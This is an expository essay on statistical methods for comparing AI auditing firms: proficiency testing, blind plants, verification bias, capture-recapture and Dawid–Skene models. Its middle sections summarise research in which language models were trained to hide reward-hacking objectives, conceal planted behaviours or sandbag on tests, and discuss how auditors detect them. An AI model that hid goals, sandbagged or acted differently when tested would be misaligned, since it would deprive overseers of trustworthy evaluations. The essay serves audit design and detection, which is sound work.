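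The inspectors in the programme spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague for 16 weeks. Ho compared the two groups on more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors did alone. Peer review increased the number of violations cited by 17% to 19%. The increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the group also became more consistent, although Ho and Elias note that substantial differences remained. Because the department chose the groups at random, peer review very probably caused the change. But nobody knew the true number of violations in those kitchens, so the trial can't show how much of the increase was better detection and how much was false alarms.

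If firms hold such discussions before giving their verdicts, they will probably agree more, but the organiser can no longer treat the verdicts as separate evidence for a ranking. The inspectors rightly scored first and talked afterwards. Auditing firms could also talk once the organiser has locked their verdicts, although competitors may be less willing than colleagues to explain how they found something.

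### How laboratories score one another

Chemistry laboratories have long used a version of this procedure called proficiency testing, which Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006) describe in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*. A provider prepares a material, makes sure it is uniform and stable, and sends samples to the participating laboratories. The laboratories measure the samples and report their results by a deadline. Until then, the provider keeps secret the value it will score them against.

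The usual statistical rules are in ISO 13528, an international standard that covers inspection bodies and individuals as well as laboratories (ISO, 2015). If nobody knows the true value, the provider can use a consensus of the reported results. One extreme result can distort a plain average, and according to *Standards and Guidelines for the Statistical Treatment of PT Data* (Subramanian, 2021), the standard prefers Algorithm A. This method starts from the median and a measure of spread that extreme results barely affect. It moves any result more than 1.5 times the spread from the centre back to that limit, recalculates the centre and spread, and repeats until they stop changing.

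Each laboratory then gets a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − consensus value) / standard deviation for the assessment.

The standard deviation in the formula is the variation that the provider considers acceptable. By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and a score of 3 or above, or −3 or below, requires action.

Suppose several auditing firms measure how often attacks get past the same safeguard. The consensus is 20%, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, and one firm reports 32%. Its z-score is 3, so the organiser of a laboratory proficiency test would ask it to look for a mistake. In chemistry, a reading that is too high is as bad as one that is too low, but an auditing firm may report a high rate because it alone found the best attack. An organiser who uses z-scores to compare auditors should therefore investigate high results before penalising the firms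 that report them.

There are also few AI auditing firms, which makes a consensus less certain. Eurachem, a network of European chemistry organisations, gives the standard's formula for that uncertainty as 1.25 × spread / √(number of participants). The uncertainty is 25% of the spread in results with 25 laboratories, but would be 72% with three firms. A consensus of three firms would therefore be little better than one firm's opinion.

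Proficiency testing also separates a laboratory's repeatability from reproducibility, which is how closely results agree when different laboratories measure the same thing. The two are related by

reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + variance between laboratories.

If repeated measurements of a failure rate have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points within each firm and 5 across firms, the variance between firms is 25 − 9 = 16. Lasting differences between the firms then account for 64% of the total variance (16/25), and chance within each firm accounts for the rest. The current edition of the standard (ISO, 2022) includes using such figures from an earlier study to decide how much variation is acceptable in the next one.

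Thompson and colleagues warn that laboratories use their test scores to win customers, which tempts them to make a special effort on the tests. Organisers mostly can't detect this. Some organisers send the sample through an ordinary customer so that the laboratory doesn't know it is a test. That would be harder with an AI audit, because a firm that has to register its methods with an organiser can guess that it is in a comparison.

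### Measuring agreement

For yes/no verdicts, the obvious measure is the share of checks on which two firms agree. But firms that rarely flag anything will agree on most checks by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often we would expect the firms to agree if their flags were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *CUAAudit* (2026) uses kappa to compare AI models that judge whether other AI systems have completed tasks on a computer.

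In the insurer's comparison, if firms A and B make independent errors, their verdicts on the 400 checks should look like this on average:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 59 | 51 | 110 |
| A does not flag | 41 | 249 | 290 |
| Total | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Firms A and B agree on 308 of 400 checks, or 77%. A flags 27.5% of checks and B flags 25%, so chance agreement is 0.275 × 0.25 + 0.725 × 0.75 = 0.6125. Kappa is therefore (0.77 − 0.6125) / (1 − 0.6125), or about 0.41.

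Kappa compares two firms that have answered the same checks. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of firms and copes with missing answers, so it suits the rotating design. It is

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

The observed disagreement is the average disagreement between pairs of verdicts on the same check. The expected disagreement is the average between two verdicts drawn at random from all the firms' verdicts. For the insurer's three firms, pairs disagree 24.2% of the time. A quarter of all their verdicts are flags, so two random verdicts would differ about 37.5% of the time, and alpha is about 0.36.

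Two firms can agree more than A and B do and still miss more real problems, so values like these are not necessarily a sign of poor auditing. Suppose two other firms, F and G, rely on the same public test suite and answer the same 400 checks. Both flag the same 50 real problems and raise the same 20 false alarms, and each also finds 5 real problems that the other misses. They agree on 390 checks, and their kappa is 0.92. Yet each misses 45 of the 100 real problems, while A misses 20 and B misses 30. Together, F and G find 60 of the problems, compared with 94 for A and B.

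Firms can make the same mistakes without sharing a test suite. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies an older theory about software, by Eckhardt and Lee, to AI audits. In that theory, separately written programs fail on the same inputs because those inputs are hard for everyone. Likewise, firms could miss the same well-hidden flaw even if they have never communicated.

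Kappa also changes with the prevalence of problems. If only 10 of the 400 checks involved a real problem, A and B would agree slightly more often, on 81.5% of checks, but their kappa would fall to about 0.10 even though both firms were as skilled as before. So the organiser shouldn't compare kappas from systems with very different numbers of problems, or require every pair of firms to reach a minimum kappa.

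### Scoring firms against the majority

Agreement between two firms doesn't show which of them is better. With three firms, the insurer can treat the majority verdict on each check as if it were correct. A firm then loses a mark whenever the other two agree on a different verdict.

If the firms' errors are independent, we can work out what this does to their scores. On a check that hides a real problem, Firm A disagrees with the majority if it misses the problem and the others flag it (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084), or if it flags the problem and the others miss it (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096). On a sound check, the corresponding figures are 0.081 and 0.009. A quarter of the checks hide a problem, so A's apparent error rate is 0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.1125. The same calculation for B and C gives these averages:

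| | True errors in 400 checks | True error rate | Disagreements with the majority | Apparent error rate | Disagreements in which the firm was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50 | 0.125 | 45 | 0.1125 | 12.3 |
| Firm B | 60 | 0.150 | 47 | 0.1175 | 8.3 |
| Firm C | 70 | 0.175 | 53 | 0.1325 | 6.3 |

Majority disagreement ranks the firms in the right order but understates the gaps between them. C makes 20 more errors than A but disagrees with the majority only 8 more times, and B makes 10 more errors than A but disagrees only 2 more times. This happens partly because an error doesn't count against a firm when another firm makes the same one. The best firm also has the most disagreements that come from being right when the other two are wrong.

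Chance can more easily reverse smaller gaps. In a single comparison of 400 checks, B would look better than A about 40% of the time. If the insurer knew the correct answers, this would happen about 14% of the time.

The majority verdict here is wrong on about 30 of the 400 checks, fewer than any single firm. Nearly all of its advantage comes from avoiding false alarms, and it misses about 21 of the 100 real problems, slightly more than Firm A does alone. The majority does much worse when problems are harder to find. If three firms each found 30% of the real problems, the majority would catch about 22% of them, and with five such firms it would catch about 16%.

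Majorities also go wrong in practice. Berriche and colleagues looked for cybersecurity questions on which most AI models disagreed with the official answer, a possible sign of an error in that answer. An automated checker with a search tool examined 998 of these cases. It confirmed an error in the official answer in 23.8% of them, but supported the official answer over the majority's in 65.4%. These were disputed questions, so majorities are presumably right more often elsewhere. AI models may also share more mistakes than auditing firms do, and shared mistakes can do more than shrink the gaps between firms.

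A latent class model, which estimates each firm's accuracy from the whole pattern of verdicts, can undo the shrinkage if the errors are independent. The insurer could also investigate the flags that only one firm raised. In this example there would be about 92, of which about 19 would be real problems that majority scoring had counted as false alarms.

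## Securing some known answers

The insurer's three firms disagree on about 145 of the 400 checks. To learn which firms are right, the insurer needs verified checks, whose correct answers it has established independently of the firms. It can plant problems itself, have a trusted party repeat part of a firm's work without warning (a backcheck), pay experts to investigate disputed findings, or wait for incidents. These methods are all expensive or slow, so the insurer will probably verify only a fraction of the checks.

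### Planted problems

With planted problems, scoring is nearly free. Most of the cost comes earlier, in building each flaw and proving that it works.

Researchers have run several exercises like this, mostly to test auditing methods rather than to compare firms. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to have, and conceal, an objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. This is encouraging for auditing in general, but one planted problem isn't enough to rank the teams. If four equally skilled teams each had a 75% chance of success, exactly three would succeed about 42% of the time.

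AuditBench is much larger. It has 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat each audit 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run the agent named ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right.

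With only an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful extra tool, which used a second model to write many passages for the audited model to continue. Tools for inspecting the model's internals generally helped less, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Stronger agents than Haiku 4.5 now exist and would presumably find more.

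The most worrying result for a ranking is how much success depended on the way the flaws were planted. Average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest models, but on the hardest ones no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Success also depended on which behaviour was planted. With summaries from an automated tester called Petri, the agent found a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without. If the agent with Petri and the agent without it were competing firms, the organiser could put either one first by choosing which behaviour to plant. It seems safer to write a long and varied list of flaws before knowing which firms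 will take part, and then pick from it at random.

AuditBench also doesn't penalise the nine wrong guesses that may accompany a right one, so it measures something like sensitivity but not specificity. To measure false alarms, the organiser needs harmless decoys. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid their true abilities during tests. The other three were harmless decoys, though some had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. Another team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could question the models and inspect their internal activity, but not train them.

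The auditing team flagged all three harmless models and only one of the two sandbaggers, so it was right about one of the five models. It was also confident that only one model was fit for deployment, and that model was a sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right, while coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues warn that they tested too few models to estimate error rates. Still, without harmless models, the game would not have revealed the team's biggest weakness, its false positives.

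The rules of that game are worth copying. A sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task once its makers unlocked its full ability, and a harmless model could score no more than 5 points below the original. A referee enforced both rules. Without such checks, a planted flaw might not work, and a firm that correctly reported nothing would be recorded as having missed it.

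The organiser also has to decide how many flaws to plant in each system. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), language models searched computer files for security flaws. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, found 91% of the flaws when each file had one, but only 39% when each file had nine. People may be less affected, but a firm that has already found four serious flaws might reasonably think its job is done. Planting only a few flaws in each system avoids this, but the organiser then has to prepare more systems.

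### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small, recognisable part of a model, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbagging models were made by people trying to fool the auditors, and that a model trained directly to underperform needn't reason about it in writing, where an auditor might notice. They add, however, that a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might adapt to resist detection.

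If a firm finds 80% of planted problems, the insurer can't assume it finds 80% of natural ones. A ranking needs only the weaker assumption that firms which do better on planted problems also do better on natural ones. Even this is uncertain, because the tools in AuditBench that did best on one type of model often did badly on another.

One way to test the assumption is to give the firms an earlier version of a developer's system, containing real problems that the developer has since found and fixed. These flaws occurred naturally, but they include only problems that someone was able to find, and a firm may have read about some of them. If the firms finish in roughly the same order on old flaws as on planted ones, the organiser can trust the planted ones more.

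### Can firms recognise a test?

Forensic laboratories have more experience with this than anyone in AI. Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center, which mostly serves the city's police, has mixed fake cases into its analysts' real work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality division invents suspects, buys blood with a known alcohol content and collects bullets from guns that police are about to destroy. The division then submits the evidence through the police property room in the usual packaging.

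By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 fake cases and recognised 51 of them (about 6%). Sometimes they noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, and once that a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. A firearms examiner correctly identified a fake because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. Analysts get a gift card for spotting a fake and pay $1 for a wrong guess. They must also give their reasons, which the quality division uses to make better fakes. An audit organiser could run the same scheme after the firms submit their verdicts, and separately score any plants that a firm recognised.

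The secrecy guards against laboratories' tendency to make a special effort when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a national study from 1977 in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples they didn't know were tests. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a laboratory may measure a declared test sample several times and report the average, even though it measures routine samples once. An AI auditing firm could likewise make 200 attempts on a check it suspects is a test and ten on each of the others.

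When firms know they are being compared, the organiser can hide only which flaws it planted. To hide the test itself, a developer would have to plant a flaw and then commission what looks like an ordinary audit. Houston's crime lab needed similar help from the police, who supplied case numbers and let the lab's quality division submit requests in officers' names.

Fake cases make up about 5% of Houston's casework, and Hundl and colleagues think running such a programme takes at least two full-time staff. Supplies were cheap except in toxicology, which spent about $29,000 on them in 2018. Planting flaws in a frontier AI system would probably cost more, since the developer's engineers have to build them and keep them out of the live product. In the insurer's comparison, 5% of the checks is 20. If all 20 hid planted problems, Firm B, the worse firm, would still do at least as well as Firm A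 nearly 30% of the time. Twenty such checks may keep firms careful, but they are too few to rank two similar firms.

The difficulty of the cases is another problem. Houston's analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, which could mean that they are excellent or that the cases were easy. The definition of satisfactory is also generous, because the laboratory doesn't count a justified "inconclusive" as an error. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners in 51 fake cases never wrongly matched two items or wrongly ruled out a match. But they called about 40% of the comparisons inconclusive, including 74% of the comparisons between items from different guns. An auditing firm could also keep a perfect record by declining to answer anything hard, unless the organiser's rule for unanswered checks prevents it.

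Commercial tests of firearms examiners usually show error rates of 1% or less, according to Scurich and Albright (2026) in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*. The president of a major supplier has acknowledged commercial pressure to make such tests easier. In 2023 the same supplier issued a harder test, in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun. One was easy to rule out. On the other three, examiners wrongly reported a match 19.2% of the time, and some had assumed that at least one bullet must match.

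The organiser should plant flaws of varying difficulty, because it can't rank the firms if they all score 99%. It should also include systems with no planted flaws, so that firms can't assume there is something to find. It probably shouldn't depend on fees from the firms it tests.

### Backchecks

In a backcheck, a trusted party reruns some of a firm's tests or rereads the same file, and the firm doesn't know in advance which of its checks will be repeated. Backchecks use the real system, so nobody has to worry about whether the problem is realistic. Researchers have used them with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

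The trusted party can also work harder than the firm did, for example by trying an exploit 200 times where the firm tried ten, but this makes each check more expensive. The insurer also has to find someone who is at least as competent as the firms and whom the developer will trust with access, and there may be few candidates.

A backcheck that follows the firm's own method will repeat the firm's blind spots, such as testing only from accounts that make the model cautious. It can confirm that the firm did the work it reported, but not that the work was good enough. It is better to let the trusted party choose its own method for at least some checks.

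The trusted party also shouldn't know what the firm concluded. Scurich and Albright describe a European study of firearms cases in which the odds of a second examiner disagreeing with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. Some of the extra disagreements may have been mistakes, since the ground truth in those cases was unknown, but a second opinion that mostly copies the first isn't worth paying for.

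### Expert investigation

The insurer could instead give the disputed checks to a panel of experts, who can rerun exploits, request records that no firm asked for and hear each firm's explanation. Investigating all 145 disputes would take 290 working days if each took an expert two days, so the insurer might give the panel only some of them.

Even a small rate of expert error can affect the firms' scores more than one might expect. Suppose that the panel investigated all 400 checks and mislabelled a random 5% of the real problems and a random 5% of the sound checks. It would label 110 checks as real problems, of which 15 would be sound. Firm A would have flagged about 77 or 78 of the 110, so its measured sensitivity would be about 70% instead of 80%. The other firms' scores would also fall, so the ranking should stay the same. It might change if the experts tended to make the same mistakes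 as one of the firms, because that firm would get credit for its errors. The panel shouldn't see which firm gave which verdict, and the organiser can mix in some undisputed checks so that the panel can't assume the firms disagreed about every check it sees.

Sometimes even good experts have no reliable answer to compare with. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) audits a motion-capture system by comparing its estimates of people's limb lengths with tape measurements. But a tape measure can't reach the bones either, and people disagree about whether a forearm's length means the length of a bone or the distance between two points on the skin. The paper suggests treating each method as provisionally true and examining the assumptions behind both. This is sensible in an audit, but it doesn't give the insurer a correct answer. The organiser may have to report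 some checks, such as whether a safety chief has real power, as unresolved and show whether the ranking depends on them.

### Incidents that surface later

Incidents cost the organiser almost nothing, and nobody can dismiss them as artificial. But they arrive late, and they are a skewed sample because problems are more likely to come to light when they affect popular systems or when attackers can make money from them.

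When several firms audit the same system and the developer repairs everything that any of them flags, the remaining incidents will come from problems that all the firms missed. These incidents can't help rank the firms, since every firm made the same mistake, but they can reveal a shared blind spot. If Firms A, B and C make errors independently, only about 2 of the 100 real problems should be missed by all three, so even five or six incidents would suggest that their errors are related.

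### Choosing which checks to verify

The obvious approach is for the insurer to verify every check that at least one firm flagged, because those checks are the most likely to reveal problems. This would cover nearly all the real problems but leave out most of the sound checks. Each firm correctly leaves 90% of the sound checks unflagged, so if their errors are independent, all three leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of them unflagged. The insurer would therefore verify only about 81 of the 300 sound checks.

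| | All 400 checks | Only checks that some firm flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 100 | 98 |
| Sound checks | 300 | 81 |
| Firm A's false alarms | 30 | 30 |
| Firm A's sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Firm A's specificity | 0.90 | 0.63 |

All 30 of Firm A's false alarms are among the 81 sound checks, so its specificity appears to be 51/81, or 0.63. Statisticians call this distortion verification bias.

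Verification bias has a large effect in medicine. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, studied 403 men who each had three screening tests for prostate cancer. With one exception, only men with at least one positive result had a biopsy. The specificity of the MRI scan was 50.7% among the men who had biopsies, and 78.9% after correction. The correction assumed that men without a biopsy had cancer as often as men with the same test results who had one. But of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because software had spotted something on his scan. The corrected specificity is surely closer to the truth, but one man's result isn't enough to estimate how many cancers all three tests missed. Day and colleagues repeat the usual advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

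The insurer can do this by sorting the checks into groups according to the firms' verdicts and verifying a random share of every group. Each verified check then counts as one divided by its chance of selection, so a check from a group in which the insurer verified one in ten counts as ten checks. This is inverse-probability weighting. For example:

| | Checks | Real problems | Share verified | Checks verified | Each counts as |
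|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three firms flag | 34 | 34 | 1 in 3 | 11 | 3 |
| The firms disagree | 145 | 64 | 1 in 2 | 73 | 2 |
| No firm flags | 221 | 2 | 1 in 10 | 22 | 10 |

On average, the insurer will find about 40 sound checks among the verified disputes, which count as 81 after rounding, and nearly 22 among the checks that no firm flagged, which count as 219, for a total of 300. Firm A will have flagged about 15 of the verified sound checks, all disputed, and these count as 30. Its estimated specificity is 1 − 30/300 = 0.90, which is correct. The insurer has verified 106 checks instead of 400.

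The large weights make the estimates less stable. There are about 2 real problems among the checks that no firm flagged, and a sample of 22 will miss both about 81% of the time. Firm A's sensitivity is then estimated at about 82%. If the sample includes one of the problems, that problem counts as ten and the estimate drops to about 74%. Arifin and Yusof (2025) describe a similar trade-off in medical testing in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, where an earlier method based on inverse probabilities had little bias but larger standard errors than other corrections. The insurer can reduce the instability by verifying more of the unflagged checks, or by combining verified and unverified checks in one estimate.

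A sample of 22 is also too small to establish that the firms missed almost nothing. If all three had missed the same 25 problems, about 6% of such samples would contain none of those problems.

If the insurer only wants to rank these three firms, it can ignore the unflagged checks. Firms that give the same verdict on a check are either all right or all wrong, so only the disputed checks can separate them. Verifying all 145 would show how many more problems A found than B on these checks, and how their false alarms compare, however the insurer weighs each kind of error.

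The bias makes comparisons between scores from different groups of firms misleading. If Firm A had competed only against B, they would have flagged 57 sound checks between them, and A's specificity would have appeared to be 0.47. With a fourth firm of the same specificity, A's specificity would have appeared to be 0.71. In the rotating design with seven firms, each system has a different trio of auditors, so a firm's uncorrected score would depend partly on how many false alarms its rivals raised.

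The weighting works only if the checks the insurer verifies in each group are chosen at random. The organiser should draw them after the firms have submitted their verdicts, and the developer shouldn't be able to veto any. Replacing difficult checks with easier ones would make the ranking mostly measure performance on problems that are easy to confirm.

### Estimating how many problems nobody found

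Some audits produce lists of problems instead of answers to fixed checks, so there are no unflagged checks to sample. The organiser can still estimate how many problems are missing from the lists by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks.

Suppose one firm lists 40 problems, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second firm found 20 of the first firm's 40 problems, or half of them. If it also found half of all the problems there are, its 30 must be half of the total:

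estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists contain 50 different problems, so about 10 were on neither list. Chapman's formula, a common adjustment for small numbers, gives (41 × 31 / 21) − 1, or about 59.5 problems in total.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The system stayed the same between the two audits.
- Every listed problem is real. If 10 of the first firm's problems were false alarms that the other firm didn't list, the estimate should be 30 × 30 / 20 = 45.
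- The organiser can tell when both firms have found the same problem.
- Finding a problem is independent between the firms, so one firm is no more likely to find it because the other did.
- All the problems are equally easy to find, at least for one of the firms.

The last assumption is almost certainly false for AI systems, and the error can be very large. Suppose there are really 150 problems. Both firms always find 18 easy ones. Of the other 132, the first firm finds one in six, which is 22, and the second finds one in eleven, which is 12. On average, they have 2 of these in common. Their lists again have 40 and 30 problems with 20 in common, so the estimate is still 60, but the firms have missed 100 problems instead of 10. When every firm finds the easy problems, the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

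The estimate can also be too high. If one firm specialises in bias and the other in security, they might list 40 and 30 problems with only 2 in common, and the formula would estimate a total of 600. The organiser should use the formula separately for each type of problem, and only where both firms were looking for that type.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to decide whether to inspect a document again after several inspectors have listed its defects. They found that it tends to underestimate the number of defects. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) attributes this to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet, and proposes a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues)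 compares several models and finds that the underestimation was substantial and that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The insurer is below that minimum with three firms, as are the many buyers who will have only two.

*Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reviewed the field and found that most evaluations recommended a model that allows some defects to be easier to find than others. In its simplest form, the model estimates the total as the number of different problems found plus (k − 1)/k times the number that only one inspector found, where k is the number of inspectors. In the two lists above, 30 of the 50 problems appear on only one list, so the estimate is 50 + 30/2 = 65. If the real total is 150, this is only slightly better than 60, because two lists don't contain enough information about the hard problems.

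The underestimate is worse when firms work in the same way. Firms F and G, which rely on the same public test suite, each found 55 of the 100 real problems, with 50 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 55 × 55 / 50 = 60.5. Together they found 60 different problems, so they seem to have missed almost none, when they actually missed 40. A and B found 80 and 70 real problems independently, with 56 in common, so the formula gives 80 × 70 / 56 = 100, the correct total.

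*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how hard this failure is to notice. Theodoro used capture-recapture to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from its logs. In a live trial that combined two activity logs with a record of the system's final state, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. With the activity logs alone, which lost records at the same time, it contained the true number in only 10. In an earlier simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final-state record couldn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was hardly wider than before.

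For audits, this suggests adding a firm that uses a different method, such as reviewing code and records if the others attack the system from outside. If it finds many real problems within the same scope that the others missed, the earlier estimate was probably too low.

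## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Verified checks are expensive, but the insurer could learn quite a lot without any, provided that the firms make their errors independently. Each of the 400 checks gets one of eight combinations of verdicts, from flags by all three firms to flags by none. How often each combination turns up depends on how accurate the firms are and how common real problems are, so the insurer can look for the accuracy figures that best fit the counts.

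### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate error rates from patient records when nobody knew the true answers. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of such methods, describes their example of five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery.

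For yes/no checks, the model has three ingredients. A check hides a real problem with probability p, the prevalence. If it does, each firm flags it with probability s, the firm's sensitivity. If it doesn't, the firm flags it with probability f, its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. Conditional independence lets us multiply the firms' probabilities, so the chance that A and B flag a check and C doesn't is

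p × sA × sB × (1 − sC) + (1 − p) × fA × fB × (1 − fC).

With the insurer's true figures, this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.06275, or about 25 checks in 400. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities for all 400 checks gives the likelihood, the probability of seeing exactly these verdicts if a particular guess about prevalence and accuracy were right. The best estimates are those that maximize the likelihood. The model also works for severity grades, using a table for each firm that shows how often it reports each grade for each possible correct grade.

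Dawid and Skene found the best estimates with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the answers and scoring the firms:

1. Start with a rough guess at the correct answers, such as the majority verdicts. In the insurer's comparison, the majority flags about 87 checks.
2. Score each firm as if the guess were right. Firm A's sensitivity comes out at 0.87.
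3. Use the scores to work out the chance that each check hides a real problem (the expectation step). A check that only A flags goes from 0% to 13%.
4. Score the firms again, counting such a check as 13% of a real problem and 87% of a sound check (the maximisation step). A's sensitivity falls to 0.85.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

After another round, A's sensitivity is 0.84, and it keeps falling slowly towards the correct 0.80. Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure". The table shows its final result if the firms' errors are independent and the counts equal their averages, which is why some counts are fractions. The insurer sees only the number of checks in each row and has to infer the rest.

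| Firms that flag the check | Checks | Real problems among them | Chance of a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 33.9 | 33.6 | 99% |
| A and B | 25.1 | 22.4 | 89% |
| A and C | 17.1 | 14.4 | 84% |
| B and C | 11.1 | 8.4 | 76% |
| A only | 33.9 | 9.6 | 28% |
| B only | 29.9 | 5.6 | 19% |
| C only | 27.9 | 3.6 | 13% |
| None | 221.1 | 2.4 | 1% |

If the insurer had to answer yes or no on each check, it would still follow the majority every time, because two flags always put the chance above 50% and one flag never does. The model helps by scoring the firms more fairly. Majority scoring counts all 34 of A's lone flags as errors, while the model gives A credit for more than a quarter of them.

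Walter and Irwig applied the model to three radiologists who examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Judged against the majority, the radiologists missed 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8% of cases. The model's estimates were 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, so comparison with the majority had made all three look much better than they probably were. But the model estimated that only about 90 of the men had the condition, and the standard errors of the miss rates were 11 to 17 percentage points, so even 1,692 X-rays gave no firm evidence that the second radiologist missed more cases than the others.

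EM can also produce overconfident estimates. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) warn in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that it often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A firm that happened to flag every likely problem in a small comparison would get an implausible sensitivity of 100%. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this with a weak prior assumption that raters do better than a coin toss, equivalent to about eight imagined ratings, 60% of them correct. It also allows raters to skip items, so an organiser could use it with a rotating design in which no firm audits every system.

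### How many firms it takes

With one firm, the insurer had one number, the share of checks flagged, and three unknowns. Each extra firm adds two unknowns, its sensitivity and its specificity, but doubles the number of possible combinations of verdicts. One count is always redundant because the counts have to add up to the number of checks. Walter and Irwig compare the two totals:

| Firms | Unknowns | Independent counts |
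|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three firms are therefore the minimum if all the checks come from one population. Walter (2021) calls this a "Rule of Three" in *Estimation of diagnostic test accuracy* and notes that the three observations can come from repeating one test. An organiser could in principle estimate a single firm's accuracy by having it answer every check three times, but the firm would probably repeat its own mistakes.

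A buyer with only two firms can sometimes estimate their accuracy by dividing the checks into two groups, where problems are more common in one group than in the other. Hui and Walter (1980) described this method in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. If each firm is equally accurate in both groups, there are six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences) and six independent counts, three from each group.

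Suppose half of the insurer's 400 checks came from a careful developer and included 20 real problems, while the other half came from a careless developer and included 80. On average, Firm A would flag 34 of the first developer's checks and 76 of the second's, while Firm B would flag 32 and 68. A's flags increase by 42 and B's by 36, so A responds more strongly to real problems. The number of checks that both firms flag at each developer provides the remaining information needed to calculate all six unknowns.

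Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Another study had given both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. Among them, Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%. Hui and Walter's estimates are close to these rates, even though their method used no confirmed cases. The order of the two tests is reversed, but the differences are well within the margin of error, so neither study shows which test misses more cases.

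The assumption that accuracy is the same in both groups may not hold for AI audits. A careful developer has presumably already fixed the easy problems, so a firm would find a smaller share of those that remain. Grouping the checks by something less closely related to difficulty might help, but the prevalence of problems still has to differ between the groups.

### Solving the three-firm case by hand

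With exactly three firms, the insurer doesn't need EM, because it can calculate the estimates directly. The calculation uses a number J for each firm:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = s − f.

J is 1 for a perfect firm and 0 for one that flags checks at random. It is 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C.

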